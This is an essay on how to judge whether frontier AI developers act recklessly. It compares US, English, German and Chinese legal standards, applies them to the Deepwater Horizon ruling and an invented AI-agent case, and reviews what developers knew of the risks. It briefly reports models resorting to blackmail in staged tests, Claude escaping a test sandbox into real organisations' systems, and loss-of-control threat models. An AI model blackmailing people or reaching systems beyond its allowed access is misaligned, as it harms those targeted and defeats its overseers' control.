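# How to judge whether frontier AI development is reckless, in any country

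## Who builds frontier AI and why it is called reckless

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. About a dozen companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop such models or come close. In law, people act recklessly when they knowingly run a substantial risk of harm to others without good enough reason, in a gross departure from careful conduct. Judging whether someone was reckless therefore depends on what they knew, how large the risk was, what precautions they took and why they took the risk.

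Since at least 2023, companies, officials and researchers have accused AI developers, and sometimes whole countries, of recklessness. They seldom define the word, and they use it for different things.

### Models, agents and where danger arises

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers to make the model better at predicting text, and then at the tasks its developer rewards. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so they learn what a new model can do, including anything dangerous, mostly by testing it.

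An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works towards a goal over many steps with only occasional human checks. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. According to a column in Jewish World Review, the annual report on AI safety in China by Concordia AI, a research group, describes a shift of concern from the text that AI systems produce to the actions they take.

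Danger can arise well before the public gets to use a model:

- **Training.** A model may gain a dangerous ability before anyone has measured it, and a thief who copies the weights gets everything the model can do.
- **Testing.** Testers have to provoke dangerous behaviour in order to measure it. They may switch safeguards off or hand the model hacking tools, and if the test environment leaks, the model can damage real computers.
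- **Use inside the company.** Developers put new models to work on their own software and research before release, when few outsiders know what the models can do.
- **Release.** Anyone can now use the model, including people who mean harm.

A company could cause harm through an AI agent its own staff were running, even if it released nothing. Public debate is mostly about releases because outsiders can see them.

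Three severe harms dominate the debate: cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* names these as the risks that governments should require tests for. A model that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them could give one attacker the reach of a skilled team. A model with enough biological knowledge could guide a person through making a pathogen that they could not have made alone.

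Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, and they cannot prevent or promptly stop it. Some evidence for it comes from staged experiments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described a study in which the American developer Anthropic placed leading models in scenarios that left them few options. Models from OpenAI, Google and others frequently resorted to blackmail. The scenarios were deliberately artificial, so the result shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

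Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could contribute to loss of control because new models could arrive faster than people can check them. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to three Chinese companies asking whether they were developing such systems and with what safeguards, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

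Developers explain how they address these risks in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will find, measure and limit severe risks. It usually names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. An outsider needs both, because the system card contains much of the evidence on whether the company kept the promises in its framework. Nolan notes that leading developers committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose what their models can do and to be open about their risk assessments.

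### The developers and the distance between them

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or extracting their capabilities, on an industrial scale. China rejected the charge. The Associated Press (2026) listed four companies on each side: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. These eight are the core of the field, though a few others belong with them.

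| Country | Developer | Models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude | Closed |
| United States | OpenAI | GPT | Closed, apart from gpt-oss (August 2025) |
| United States | Google | Gemini | Closed |
| United States | xAI, also called SpaceXAI | Grok | Mostly closed |
| United States | Meta | Llama, Muse | Mostly open |
| United States | Amazon | Ergo | Open |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Open |
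| China | Alibaba | Qwen | Mostly open |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi | Open |
| China | Z.ai, also called Zhipu | GLM | Open |
| China | MiniMax | MiniMax | Open for text models |
| France | Mistral | Mistral, Mixtral | Mostly open |
| Switzerland | A public consortium | A national model | Open, with data and code |

A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download the model's trained numbers, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot take the release back or stop users from removing the safeguards. Customers can use a closed model only through the company's service, where the company can watch for misuse and cut people off. Open-weight releases also share less than open-source ones, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines as including the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable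 open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) traces how Chinese companies came to champion open weights. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training, and a month later ChatGPT appeared. Many Chinese developers caught up by building on Llama, whose weights Meta had published. After DeepSeek's open model R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had kept their earlier models closed, began to publish weights too, as Interconnects recounts. Stanford HAI credits Chinese government support with a substantial part in this shift, though not the only one, and sees no guarantee that the support will last. The split between closed American models and open Chinese ones therefore reflects commercial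 and political strategy, and it can change. Amazon released Ergo's weights only on December 1, 2026.

The gap between the two countries depends on how it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

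Other estimates mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's estimate, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish, is about 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data and inflate the scores of models trained on them. Hacking is the ability that worries governments most immediately. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model at hacking, at about the level closed models had reached half a year earlier.

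Single launches can make the gap look smaller than it is. Fortune (2026) reported that one independent ranking placed Kimi K3 above every other available model when Moonshot unveiled it in July 2026. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judged it able to compete with the latest American models, but by Raschka's measure it was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights.

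All these figures compare open models with closed ones, so they approximate the gap between China and the United States only because the best open models are Chinese. They also exclude anything the companies have not released. With those caveats, a lag of three to ten months is short. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model may be available for anyone to download from a developer in another country within a year.

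Europe's developers seem to be some way behind the leaders, though the evidence is indirect. Lambert's timeline of key open models includes two late-2023 releases from Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, but every entry from the start of 2024 to August 2026 is American or Chinese.

### What people mean by "reckless"

In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". As Nolan reported it, the complaint was that outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, or whether the results called for more safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results. Marks works for a competitor, which is a reason to check the facts but not to dismiss them. If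 Hendrycks was right, xAI did take precautions, and its fault was hiding them.

Other critics call a developer reckless when it races towards a danger it has itself described. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the leading developers must improve their models more slowly. Musk agreed within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would take similar steps. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) contrasted these statements with the same companies' actions, as they were adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares to the public. The newspaper concluded that the Americans wanted to protect their market, a conclusion that suits its owner, the Chinese state. But others share the worry. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the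 most powerful AI so worried* that researchers in the field feared a race to build powerful AI while safety measures lagged. A company that has published a warning can hardly claim that it did not know about the risk, but the warning does not establish how large the risk is or whether the company's precautions match it.

Critics sometimes accuse a whole country of recklessness. In 2023 the Associated Press quoted two American security scholars, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, on the Chinese government's "reckless ambition" and its "blithe attitude toward technological risk". Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, argued in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that Americans use the belief that China ignores safety as cover for their own "reckless race to the bottom". Both charges are about conduct, so evidence could support or weaken them. Concordia AI counts roughly 60%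 more Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. This is evidence against the idea that China is indifferent to safety, although publishing research is not the same as taking precautions, and companies may ignore it.

But the argument easily shifts from what a country's developers do to which country they belong to. In his September essay, Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang called this hostile and groundless in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Amodei may be right about the dangers of a Chinese lead, but his claim is about who should hold power. It would still apply to a Chinese developer that copied every safeguard Anthropic uses, so it cannot show that the developer is reckless.

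Suspicion between the two governments makes the slide easier. Each sees AI as critical to a contest for supremacy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so each hurries to build the most powerful systems first. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher quoted in the Jewish World Review column, expects that leaders who cannot see what the other side is doing about safety will assume it is running a "reckless race".

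The same habit affects advice to customers. In October 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told businesses that they would want "more Western models on the cyber front". A Chinese expert answered, in Global Times' *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), that a developer's home country does not determine how secure its model is, and that how a customer deploys the model, isolates its data and controls access to it matters more. Friar and the newspaper each had an interest to defend, but the expert's point is sound, and it protects American developers as much as Chinese ones. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded developers on a single scale. xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French) all failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

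The institute applied the same scale to everyone, though its choice of scale is open to argument. Anyone who calls a developer reckless should be at least as consistent. A fair standard must define reckless conduct before anyone applies it to a particular case, and it must cover every developer and every government, including the accuser's own.

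## What recklessness means in law

Lawyers treat recklessness as a kind of fault between intent and negligence. People who intend harm act in order to cause it, while negligent people fail to take reasonable care. Reckless people know of the danger but don't aim to cause harm.

The boundaries are less clear than that. Rapp argues in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that American courts have failed for two hundred years to interpret the word consistently in civil cases, and other countries draw the boundaries in different places. An invented example will help to compare their laws.

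Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that writes software. In 4 of 1,000 trial runs, the agent broke into a computer it had no permission to use. Engineers could block such break-ins by restricting the agent's network access, which would delay the release by a day and cost $100,000. The executive in charge receives the test report but releases the agent on schedule, because a rival is launching a similar product that week. A month later, while working for a customer, the agent breaks into a hospital's network and disables it, and a patient dies.

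### The American criminal test

The Model Penal Code is a template for criminal laws that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. It isn't law itself, but many states have copied parts of it. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its definitions of guilty states of mind. New York's definition of "recklessly", which FindLaw reproduces, closely follows the Code's.

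Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, as reprinted by UMKC School of Law, ranks four states of mind. People cause harm purposely if they aim to cause it, and knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow. They cause it recklessly if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation. They cause it negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Where a statute names no state of mind, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness.

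The definition of recklessness has four parts, and a prosecutor must prove all of them.

*Conscious disregard* requires that the executive was aware of the risk. An executive who never saw the test report could be negligent at most, and under the Code only if failing to notice the risk was a gross deviation from reasonable care. Awareness is therefore the main difference between recklessness and negligence.

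The Code sets no percentage for a "substantial" risk. Jurors weigh the "nature and degree" of the risk, which lets them consider how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it was.

*An unjustifiable risk.* The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient, reasonably believing that the patient has no safer chance. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes them as saying that the surgeon is not reckless, however large the risk. The executive's reason, keeping up with a rival, is much weaker. American law has a separate choice-of-evils defence for people who do harm to prevent something worse.

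The conduct must be a gross deviation, meaning that it falls far below what a law-abiding person would have done. The drafters conceded that any definition of "far" would be circular. They left jurors to consider all the circumstances and decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

The last two parts overlap, because how careful someone ought to be depends partly on why they are taking the risk. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's draft *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* merged them, requiring only that a person be aware of a substantial risk and that their conduct grossly deviate from reasonable care. Keeping them separate is more useful for judging AI developers, because the evidence for each is different. Test records and security measures show what precautions a company took, while its plans and internal messages may show why it went ahead.

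### Negligence and the cost of precautions

In civil cases, where injured people sue for compensation, negligence has a broader meaning. It covers anyone who fails to take reasonable care, whether or not they noticed the danger. *Dimensions of Negligence* contrasts a person who negligently fails to foresee a risk of injury with a driver who negligently creates one. The driver may be fully aware of the risk.

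American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing costs, using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a runaway barge. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

In the example, suppose releasing the agent without the block creates a 1% chance of a serious break-in, and such a break-in would do $1 billion of harm. P × L is then $10 million. The block would cost $100,000, so leaving it out was negligent. If the block had cost $15 million, leaving it out would not have been negligent under this test. The calculation assumes the block removes the whole risk. If it removed only half the risk, its benefit would be $5 million.

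The formula leaves out what the executive knew, and it treats a precaution worth slightly more than its burden the same as one worth a hundred times its burden. Recklessness depends on both the person's knowledge and the size of that gap. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law, defines recklessness in section 2 by two conditions. First, the person knows of the risk, or knows facts that would make it obvious to someone else in their position. Second, the burden of the precaution is so slight relative to the risk that failing to take it demonstrates indifference.

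The executive's conduct fits this definition well. The expected harm was a hundred times the cost of the block, and the test report was on the executive's desk. If the block had cost $8 million, leaving it out would still have been negligent, but it would be hard to call the decision indifferent. *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained*, one of California's standard jury instructions, available on Justia, cites a case that makes a similar distinction. The court held that if a care facility knowingly broke staffing rules to cut costs, jurors could see that as different in kind from simple negligence.

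An older definition, in the Restatement (Second), is less suited to AI because its commentary requires a substantially higher probability of harm than ordinary negligence does. The newer version weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk as a whole, so disregarding a small chance of enormous harm can be reckless if the precaution would impose little burden. Many of the severe risks people attribute to frontier AI are of this kind.

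Courts define gross negligence in different ways. Judge Carl Barbier surveyed the competing definitions in his 2014 ruling on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana), and concluded that the term usually means an extreme departure from reasonable care. Gross negligence differs from ordinary negligence in degree, whereas recklessness differs from both in kind, because it involves disregarding a danger that the person knew about or had the facts to recognise. But some American courts treat gross negligence and recklessness as the same, so anyone who uses either term should define it.

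### England, Germany and China

English courts once convicted people of recklessness for failing to think about an obvious risk. That changed in October 2003 with R v G, a case about two boys aged 11 and 12 who set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, assuming the flames would die out. The fire spread and did more than £1 million of damage. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed their convictions. Under the new test, which E-lawresources' *R v G & R [2003] 3 WLR House of Lords* sets out, people are reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances they know of, to take that risk.

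The judges framed this test for criminal damage, but English courts now take the same approach to most offences. Like the Model Penal Code, it requires the person to have been aware of the risk, but it doesn't require the risk to be "substantial" or the deviation from law-abiding conduct to be "gross". An English jury could therefore find someone reckless for taking a small known risk without a decent reason.

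German criminal law splits recklessness between two categories, intention and negligence. People act with conditional intent if they recognise that harm is possible and accept it, even if they would rather it didn't happen. They act with conscious negligence if they recognise that harm is possible but seriously trust, rather than vaguely hope, that it won't happen. The difference can greatly affect the sentence, because five years in prison is the normal minimum for intentional killing and the maximum for negligent killing.

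A 2016 street race in Berlin shows how hard it can be to draw this line. Two men raced through the city centre, and one hit a car and killed its driver. A Berlin court convicted both of murder. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the verdicts, partly because the lower court had not properly considered that the racers were also endangering themselves, which could suggest that they trusted nothing would go wrong. After a retrial, the Federal Court upheld the murder conviction of the man who hit the car. AI developers who feared a catastrophe that would also kill them could similarly argue that they trusted it would not happen.

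China's Criminal Law draws a similar line. Under Article 14, a crime is intentional if people know their act will harm society and either want the harm or let it happen. Chinese lawyers call letting it happen "indirect intent". Under Article 15, a crime is negligent if people should have foreseen the harm but carelessly failed to, or if they foresaw it but too readily believed they could avoid it.

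The verdict on the executive therefore depends on the country and the executive's state of mind. The table assumes that the risk was substantial and that the executive had a poor reason for taking it.

| What the executive thought | Model Penal Code | US civil law (Restatement Third) | England | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the risk and accepted that someone might be hurt | Reckless | Reckless | Reckless | Conditional intent | Indirect intent |
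| Understood the risk but seriously trusted that the company's monitoring would prevent harm | Reckless | Reckless | Reckless | Conscious negligence | Negligence (overconfidence) |
| Read the figures but never considered what they meant | Negligent | Reckless, if the danger was obvious | Not reckless | Unconscious negligence | Negligence (carelessness) |

In the last row, US civil law is the strictest, because knowing the alarming facts can be enough to establish recklessness. An English prosecutor could not prove recklessness, but the executive might still be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, which doesn't require awareness of the risk.

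The middle row probably matters most for AI, because developers who warn of a danger and build the technology anyway usually argue that their safeguards will hold. If the executive trusted the monitoring so much that they believed no real risk remained, they would not be reckless under American criminal law or in England. But if they were confident in the monitoring and still knew it could fail, they would be reckless in the first three columns and negligent in the last two. An American who calls a developer "reckless" and a Chinese lawyer who calls one "negligent" may therefore be describing the same behaviour.

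The American approach works better as a standard for outsiders, because the German and Chinese tests depend on whether someone accepted a harm or trusted that they could avoid it. Outsiders can rarely find that out. They can more easily find evidence of warnings, test results and precautions.

### The Deepwater Horizon ruling

Companies, like individuals, can be reckless. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Explosions and fire killed eleven people on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig working on the well, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP had designed the well and directed the work. Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement.

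The US government sued BP for civil penalties. The maximum penalty was about $1,000 for each barrel spilled, but $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct (Van Hende and Wawryk, 2014, *Gross Negligence under the US Clean Water Act and General Maritime Law*).

BP was in a hurry. By April 9 the well was $60 million over budget and 54 days behind schedule, and each extra day cost about $1 million. The rig was also due at another site, where BP had to start drilling by May 16 or risk losing its lease. On April 9 BP chose to drill another 100 feet through fragile rock with little or no safety margin. An expert witness for the government called this "totally unsafe", and Judge Barbier found that profit had motivated the decision. The drilling left debris in the well, so the cement meant to seal it ended up in the wrong place.

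BP could have discovered the problem by running a cement bond log, a test of where the cement has settled. The people and equipment needed for the test were already on the rig. One of BP's engineers put the cost at about $528,000 and the time at 10 to 12 hours. Barbier concluded that BP had skipped the test mainly to save time and money.

The test would have cost about $1 million, including half a day's delay. By June 2014 BP had paid about $11 billion to individuals and businesses, according to Van Hende and Wawryk, and that was only part of the harm. Even counting only those payments, the test was worth running under Hand's formula if it lowered the chance of a blowout by more than 1 in 11,000.

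The decisive mistake came on the last evening. Before removing the heavy drilling fluid that was holding the oil and gas down, the crew had to check that the cement would hold without it. They lowered the pressure in the well. If the seal was good, the pressure would stay at zero, but on the drill pipe it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. A second pipe showed no pressure or flow because it was blocked. BP's supervisors on the rig relied on the second pipe and declared the test a success, and the Transocean crew agreed.

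About an hour later one of those supervisors, Don Vidrine, described the readings by phone to Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston. Hafle replied that a properly arranged test could not produce both readings. The call ended at 9:02 p.m. At 9:14 Vidrine ordered the crew to keep removing the fluid. They had until about 9:38 to close the well before gas rose past the valves on the seabed.

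Barbier found that both men had been reckless. After the call, Vidrine knew facts that would have led any reasonable supervisor to expect deaths, injuries and severe damage. Hafle may have been unsure which test Vidrine meant, but he could have asked, or looked at the live data on his own computer. Both knew the well had been troublesome, so they had reason to be especially careful. Repeating the test would have been a very light burden compared with the harm it could have prevented.

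As a second, independent ground, Barbier held that BP had made a series of negligent decisions that together amounted to conscious disregard of known risks. He held that BP made three of them for profit: drilling the extra 100 feet, skipping the cement test, and pumping leftover material into the well, which caused the false reading on the second pipe.

Cost and schedule pressure alone did not make BP reckless. Barbier accepted another disputed choice, the type of steel lining for the well, even though cost had influenced it. BP's engineers had debated the options thoroughly, and neither looked clearly better. His finding against Vidrine and Hafle rested on what they knew and how easily they could have acted, and did not require proof that they were trying to save money. But the pressure helps explain why BP kept accepting risks it understood, and saving money was a poor reason to accept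 them.

The judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, and found the two contractors merely negligent. Transocean's crew had misread the same test, but they never heard Hafle's warning. They also made most of their later mistakes within minutes, during an emergency, whereas BP had time to consider its choices.

Courts disagree about what gross negligence means, so Barbier tested BP's conduct against both his own definition and the stricter one that equates it with recklessness, and found BP grossly negligent under both. He held the company liable for penalties for its employees' conduct, though how a company can "know" something through its staff is a difficult question. According to JD Supra's *BP Found Grossly Negligent*, the ruling exposed BP to penalties of up to $18 billion. In 2015 BP agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle that part of the case.

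### The four elements

The American definitions and the BP ruling yield four questions that apply to a company or government anywhere:

1. **Knowledge of the risk.** Were the people in charge aware of the danger, or did they have facts that made it obvious?
2. **Size of the risk.** How likely was the harm, and how bad would it have been?
3. **Precautions taken.** What did they do to reduce the risk, and what more could they have done at a reasonable cost?
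4. **Justification for running it.** What good did they expect from taking the risk, and could they have achieved it more safely?

A charge of recklessness is justified only if the answers to all four questions count against the developer. Most public accusations address only one or two. The complaint that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card was about precautions, or at least evidence of them. The complaint that American companies are racing towards dangers they have described themselves is mainly about knowledge. Either complaint could be part of a good case, but the case would also have to address the other questions.

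The greater the possible harm, the more care people must take. Barbier borrowed an example that the American judge Joseph Story gave in 1822. Leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street for a short time is ordinary neglect, but doing the same with a bag of jewels is gross negligence. Similarly, a safety test that is adequate for a translation app may be far from adequate for an agent that can break into computers. Common practice among developers is useful evidence of what careful people do, though a whole industry can be careless.

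Some legal scholars doubt that fault-based ideas suit AI at all. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a "responsibility gap", in which neither the developer nor the user could have predicted what an autonomous agent would do. He proposes strict liability, or liability without proof of fault, for developers whose systems harm the public. He is right about dangers that no one could reasonably have anticipated, since recklessness doesn't cover them. But developers can be reckless without being able to predict the exact act. The executive in the example could not have known that the agent would attack a hospital, but the test report had shown that it sometimes broke into other people's computers.

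Even when an AI agent acts independently, its makers have made choices about it, though these may be harder to see. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI system's safety design as evidence of how much care the people behind it took. This would help especially with the third question, because investigators can inspect the design even when they cannot reconstruct what each person was thinking.

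### Recklessness without harm or a crime

People can be reckless even if nobody gets hurt. A drunk driver who gets home safely was still reckless. Vidrine was already reckless at 9:14 p.m., when the crew could still have closed the well. Many American states make it a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if no harm follows. China's Article 15 applies only if harm occurs, but since 2021 Article 134-1 has made it a crime to break certain workplace safety rules in a way that creates a real danger of serious harm.

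The BP case also shows that a company can behave badly without being legally responsible for a particular harm. Barbier called Halliburton's handling of the cement egregious, partly because it kept some tests off the record and computer simulations were destroyed after the accident. But he assigned it no fault for the cement, because he found that the defects in the mixture had not caused the blowout. Likewise, an AI developer that skips an important safety test is still careless if its model turns out to be harmless. An accident doesn't prove that a developer was reckless either, because recklessness depends on what people knew when they made the decision.

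Judging conduct before any harm occurs creates a problem of fair warning. In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, Robinson criticises American criminal codes for defining when people deserve blame for taking a risk without first stating which risks are prohibited. Developers could reasonably object to a public standard that also failed to state this.

Calling a developer reckless under such a standard isn't the same as alleging a crime. A prosecutor needs a specific offence, a defendant within the court's jurisdiction and proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to crimes that included manslaughter, admitting that its supervisors had been negligent in overseeing the pressure test. Two years later, in a civil case with a lower standard of proof, Barbier found that the handling of the same test had been reckless. Public critics can draw conclusions from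 weaker evidence than either court needed, provided they say how strong it is. They can also apply the four questions to governments, which prosecutors can seldom charge.

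## Whether the developer knew of the risk

A developer knows of a risk if the people in charge realise that its model might do serious harm, even if they aren't certain that anyone will get hurt. But it matters which danger they have in mind. Almost everyone in the industry has heard that advanced AI might escape human control, which gives a company a reason to run tests. An executive who reads that the company's newest agent broke into other people's computers in 4 of 1,000 trials knows something far more specific, and has a reason to fix the agent or hold it back.

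A chief executive's remarks about human extinction don't prove what the company knew about the chatbot it released that month, though critics often quote them as if they did. To prove that, critics need evidence about the particular model.

### How a company comes to know something

Courts treat a company as knowing what its people know, but they disagree about which people count. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, describes two main approaches. Under the identification doctrine, a company knows only what its "directing mind and will" knows, usually its directors and most senior managers. In the best-known English case, Tesco escaped conviction over a misleading price because the branch manager who had failed to check it was too junior to count as the company. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, courts add up what different employees know. An American appeals court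 did this in 1987 in a case against a bank that had not reported large cash withdrawals.

Suppose one engineer at an AI company knows that an agent sometimes breaks into computers, another knows that the customer version has no network restrictions, and the executive who approves the release knows neither fact. Under the first doctrine, the company knew neither fact, which gives managers a reason to avoid bad news. Under the second, the company knew both, even though no one there had put them together. It is hard to see how a company can consciously disregard a danger that no one in it understood.

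A rule between the two works better for public judgments. Under it, a company counts as knowing whatever reached someone with the power to delay the release, and whatever would have reached that person if managers had not arranged to keep it from them. The BP ruling is close to this, since neither Vidrine nor Hafle was a director, but either could have stopped the work.

Outsiders seldom see the internal messages that would show whether a developer knew of the risk, so they rely on other evidence. Leaders' public statements are the easiest to find but the least specific, and companies also use them to sell products. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI introduced the model as the world's most intelligent and aligned, and in the same launch rated its hacking ability at the company's highest danger level. Test results are better evidence because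 they are dated and concern one model.

Staff may know things that no published test covers. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, mentions reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear their unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Such reports can't show what managers knew. If an employee put the concern in writing to a manager, with evidence, the manager knew of it from that day.

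A company's records sometimes contain evidence of a risk before anyone looks for it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude, running with reduced safeguards, had reached the real internet and entered the working systems of three organisations (*瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告*, 2026). If nobody had noticed these cases earlier, did Anthropic know about them before the review?

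### Perrier's measure of what a company could have found out

Perrier's answer would depend on how easily the company could have looked. He proposes a score for every procedure that a company could use to establish a fact, such as searching its logs or running trials. Each procedure has an expected cost T, measured here in days, and an error rate ε, the chance that it gives a wrong answer. Its score is

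s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ*),

where τ* is a reference time chosen to suit the situation. An instant, perfect check scores 1. Suppose τ* is 30 days, and a three-day series of trials would give the wrong answer 5% of the time. The trials score 0.95/1.1, or about 0.86. The company's own score for that fact is the score of the best procedure available to it. If this passes a set threshold, Perrier treats the company as able to know the fact.

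He then uses the quality of the company's checks to tell the legal states of mind apart.

| State of mind | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Ran a reliable check and got the answer |
| Constructive knowledge | Could have run a quick, reliable check, but didn't |
| Wilful blindness | Strongly suspected the answer and deliberately avoided a check that was almost free or almost certain to be right |
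| Recklessness | Relied on a check it knew to be unreliable, or deployed a high-stakes system with no check at all |
| Negligence | Never built the systems it needed to learn about important risks |

The first row covers the most familiar kind of recklessness, in which a company runs a good test, learns that its product is dangerous and does nothing. The company has actual knowledge, and Perrier regards its failure to act as reckless.

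Perrier's proposal also helps in judging how much a reassuring test proves, because it would have companies report the worst error rate consistent with their data, not just the rate they observed. The same caution applies to tests for dangerous behaviour. If an agent breaks into no systems in 100 trials, its developer still doesn't know that it is safe, because at 95% confidence the true break-in rate could be as high as 12% by the inequality that Perrier uses, or about 3% by an exact calculation.

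But a slow test lowers the score, even if it is accurate. With the same reference time, a flawless test that took 90 days would score only 0.25, so a developer could argue that it had no practical way of learning whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. A longer reference time for graver dangers would fix this, but the result would then depend heavily on a number that Perrier doesn't supply. He doesn't supply the thresholds either. His examples are banks, drug trials and hiring software, and his simulation used two imaginary firms and 62 invented documents. The formula isn't ready for use in court, but the distinctions in the table are worth keeping because they focus attention on which checks a company had, which it ran and what it did with the results.

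### What American developers have known

OpenAI clearly knew of the hacking risk from GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. In September 2026 it rated the model "Critical" for cyber ability, the top level of its own scale and one no earlier model had reached, according to ITmedia NEWS in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). It limited the public version to defensive uses. The company had paused the model a month earlier because the model had triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The rating was a specific finding about this model, so it satisfies the first element for cyberattack but leaves the other three open.

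The evidence on loss of control is more general, though it comes from senior people. In late September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark joined more than twenty researchers in a paper that listed loss of human control among the dangers of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of AI improving AI. They warned that once it began, it might be too late to act, 凤凰网 reported. Evan Hubinger leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests alignment (whether models reliably do what people intend). According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

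Anthropic could not plausibly claim ignorance after that. Still, Hubinger was talking about future systems, so his remarks don't show that anyone at Anthropic thought a current Claude model might cause a catastrophe. The periodic risk reports Anthropic publishes are better evidence of what it believed about its existing models, since each one records the company's assessment at a particular date.

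### What Chinese developers have known

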